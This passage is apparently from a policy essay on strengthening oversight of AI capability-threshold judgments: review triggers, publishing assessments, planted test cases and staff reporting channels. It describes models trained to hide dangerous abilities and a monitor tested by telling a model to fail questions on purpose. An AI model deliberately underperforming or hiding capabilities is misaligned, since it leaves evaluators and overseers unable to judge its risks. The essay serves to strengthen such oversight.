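**Automatic triggers.** European and Californian laws already use computing power to decide which developers have extra duties. As with the 2014 list of 15 dangerous agents, people nearly always know whether the rule applies to them. But total computing power is a crude guide to danger. The leading models are all likely to exceed the European figure, so it can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and better tools can make a model more capable without further training. A trigger is more useful for deciding when an outsider must review a model. For example, a rule could require a review whenever a developer trains a model with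 three times as much computing power as the last one reviewed, whatever the developer thinks of the new model.

Publishing every assessment lets any reader compare a developer's accounts. Anthropic's risk report stated that no participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but its earlier system card had disclosed that five employees first answered differently. Publication is also the only way for readers to see how close the negative verdicts were. However, a full account of a biological or cyber test could help an attacker, and companies want to protect trade secrets. Summaries are safer but can omit crucial details. For example, METR learned only from private correspondence that one employee had never answered the question. A reasonable compromise is to publish every verdict, score and cut-off, and have a reviewer who has seen the full version report whether the omissions matter. Outside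 assessors should also name any company that withdraws from a review, which METR's agreements did not provide for.

**Planted test cases.** Nobody seems to have measured how often the people who make or review threshold judgments catch dangerous models. An organiser could give them a mix of harmless models and models trained to hide a known dangerous ability, then count how many dangerous ones they miss and how many harmless ones they flag. The English study that sent dummy applications to research ethics committees shows that reviewers can receive such cases in their ordinary work without knowing it. OpenAI tested an automated monitor in a similar way by telling GPT-6 Astra to fail questions on purpose. The monitor did poorly, and that result was more informative than any general assurance would have been. Good planted cases would be expensive to make, though, and a deliberately hidden ability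 may be easier or harder to find than one developers have overlooked. Small tests also prove little. An assessor who catches only 74% of dangerous models would still have about a 5% chance of catching all ten in a test of ten (0.74¹⁰).

**Protected channels for staff.** Employees can see rushed tests and discarded results that no outside reviewer would know to ask for. California's law protects workers who assess or manage safety risks at AI companies if they report serious dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, to also send a board member any complaint about the official in charge of the policy, and to show the unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. There is little evidence that such channels work, because the known complaints about threshold judgments came from outsiders.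 Reports may also stay inside the company. Anthropic has to tell its board about a confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk, but it does not have to tell the public. Employees may misunderstand a decision they saw only part of, so someone independent would have to investigate their reports. If only a few people ran a test, others may be able to work out who complained about it anonymously.
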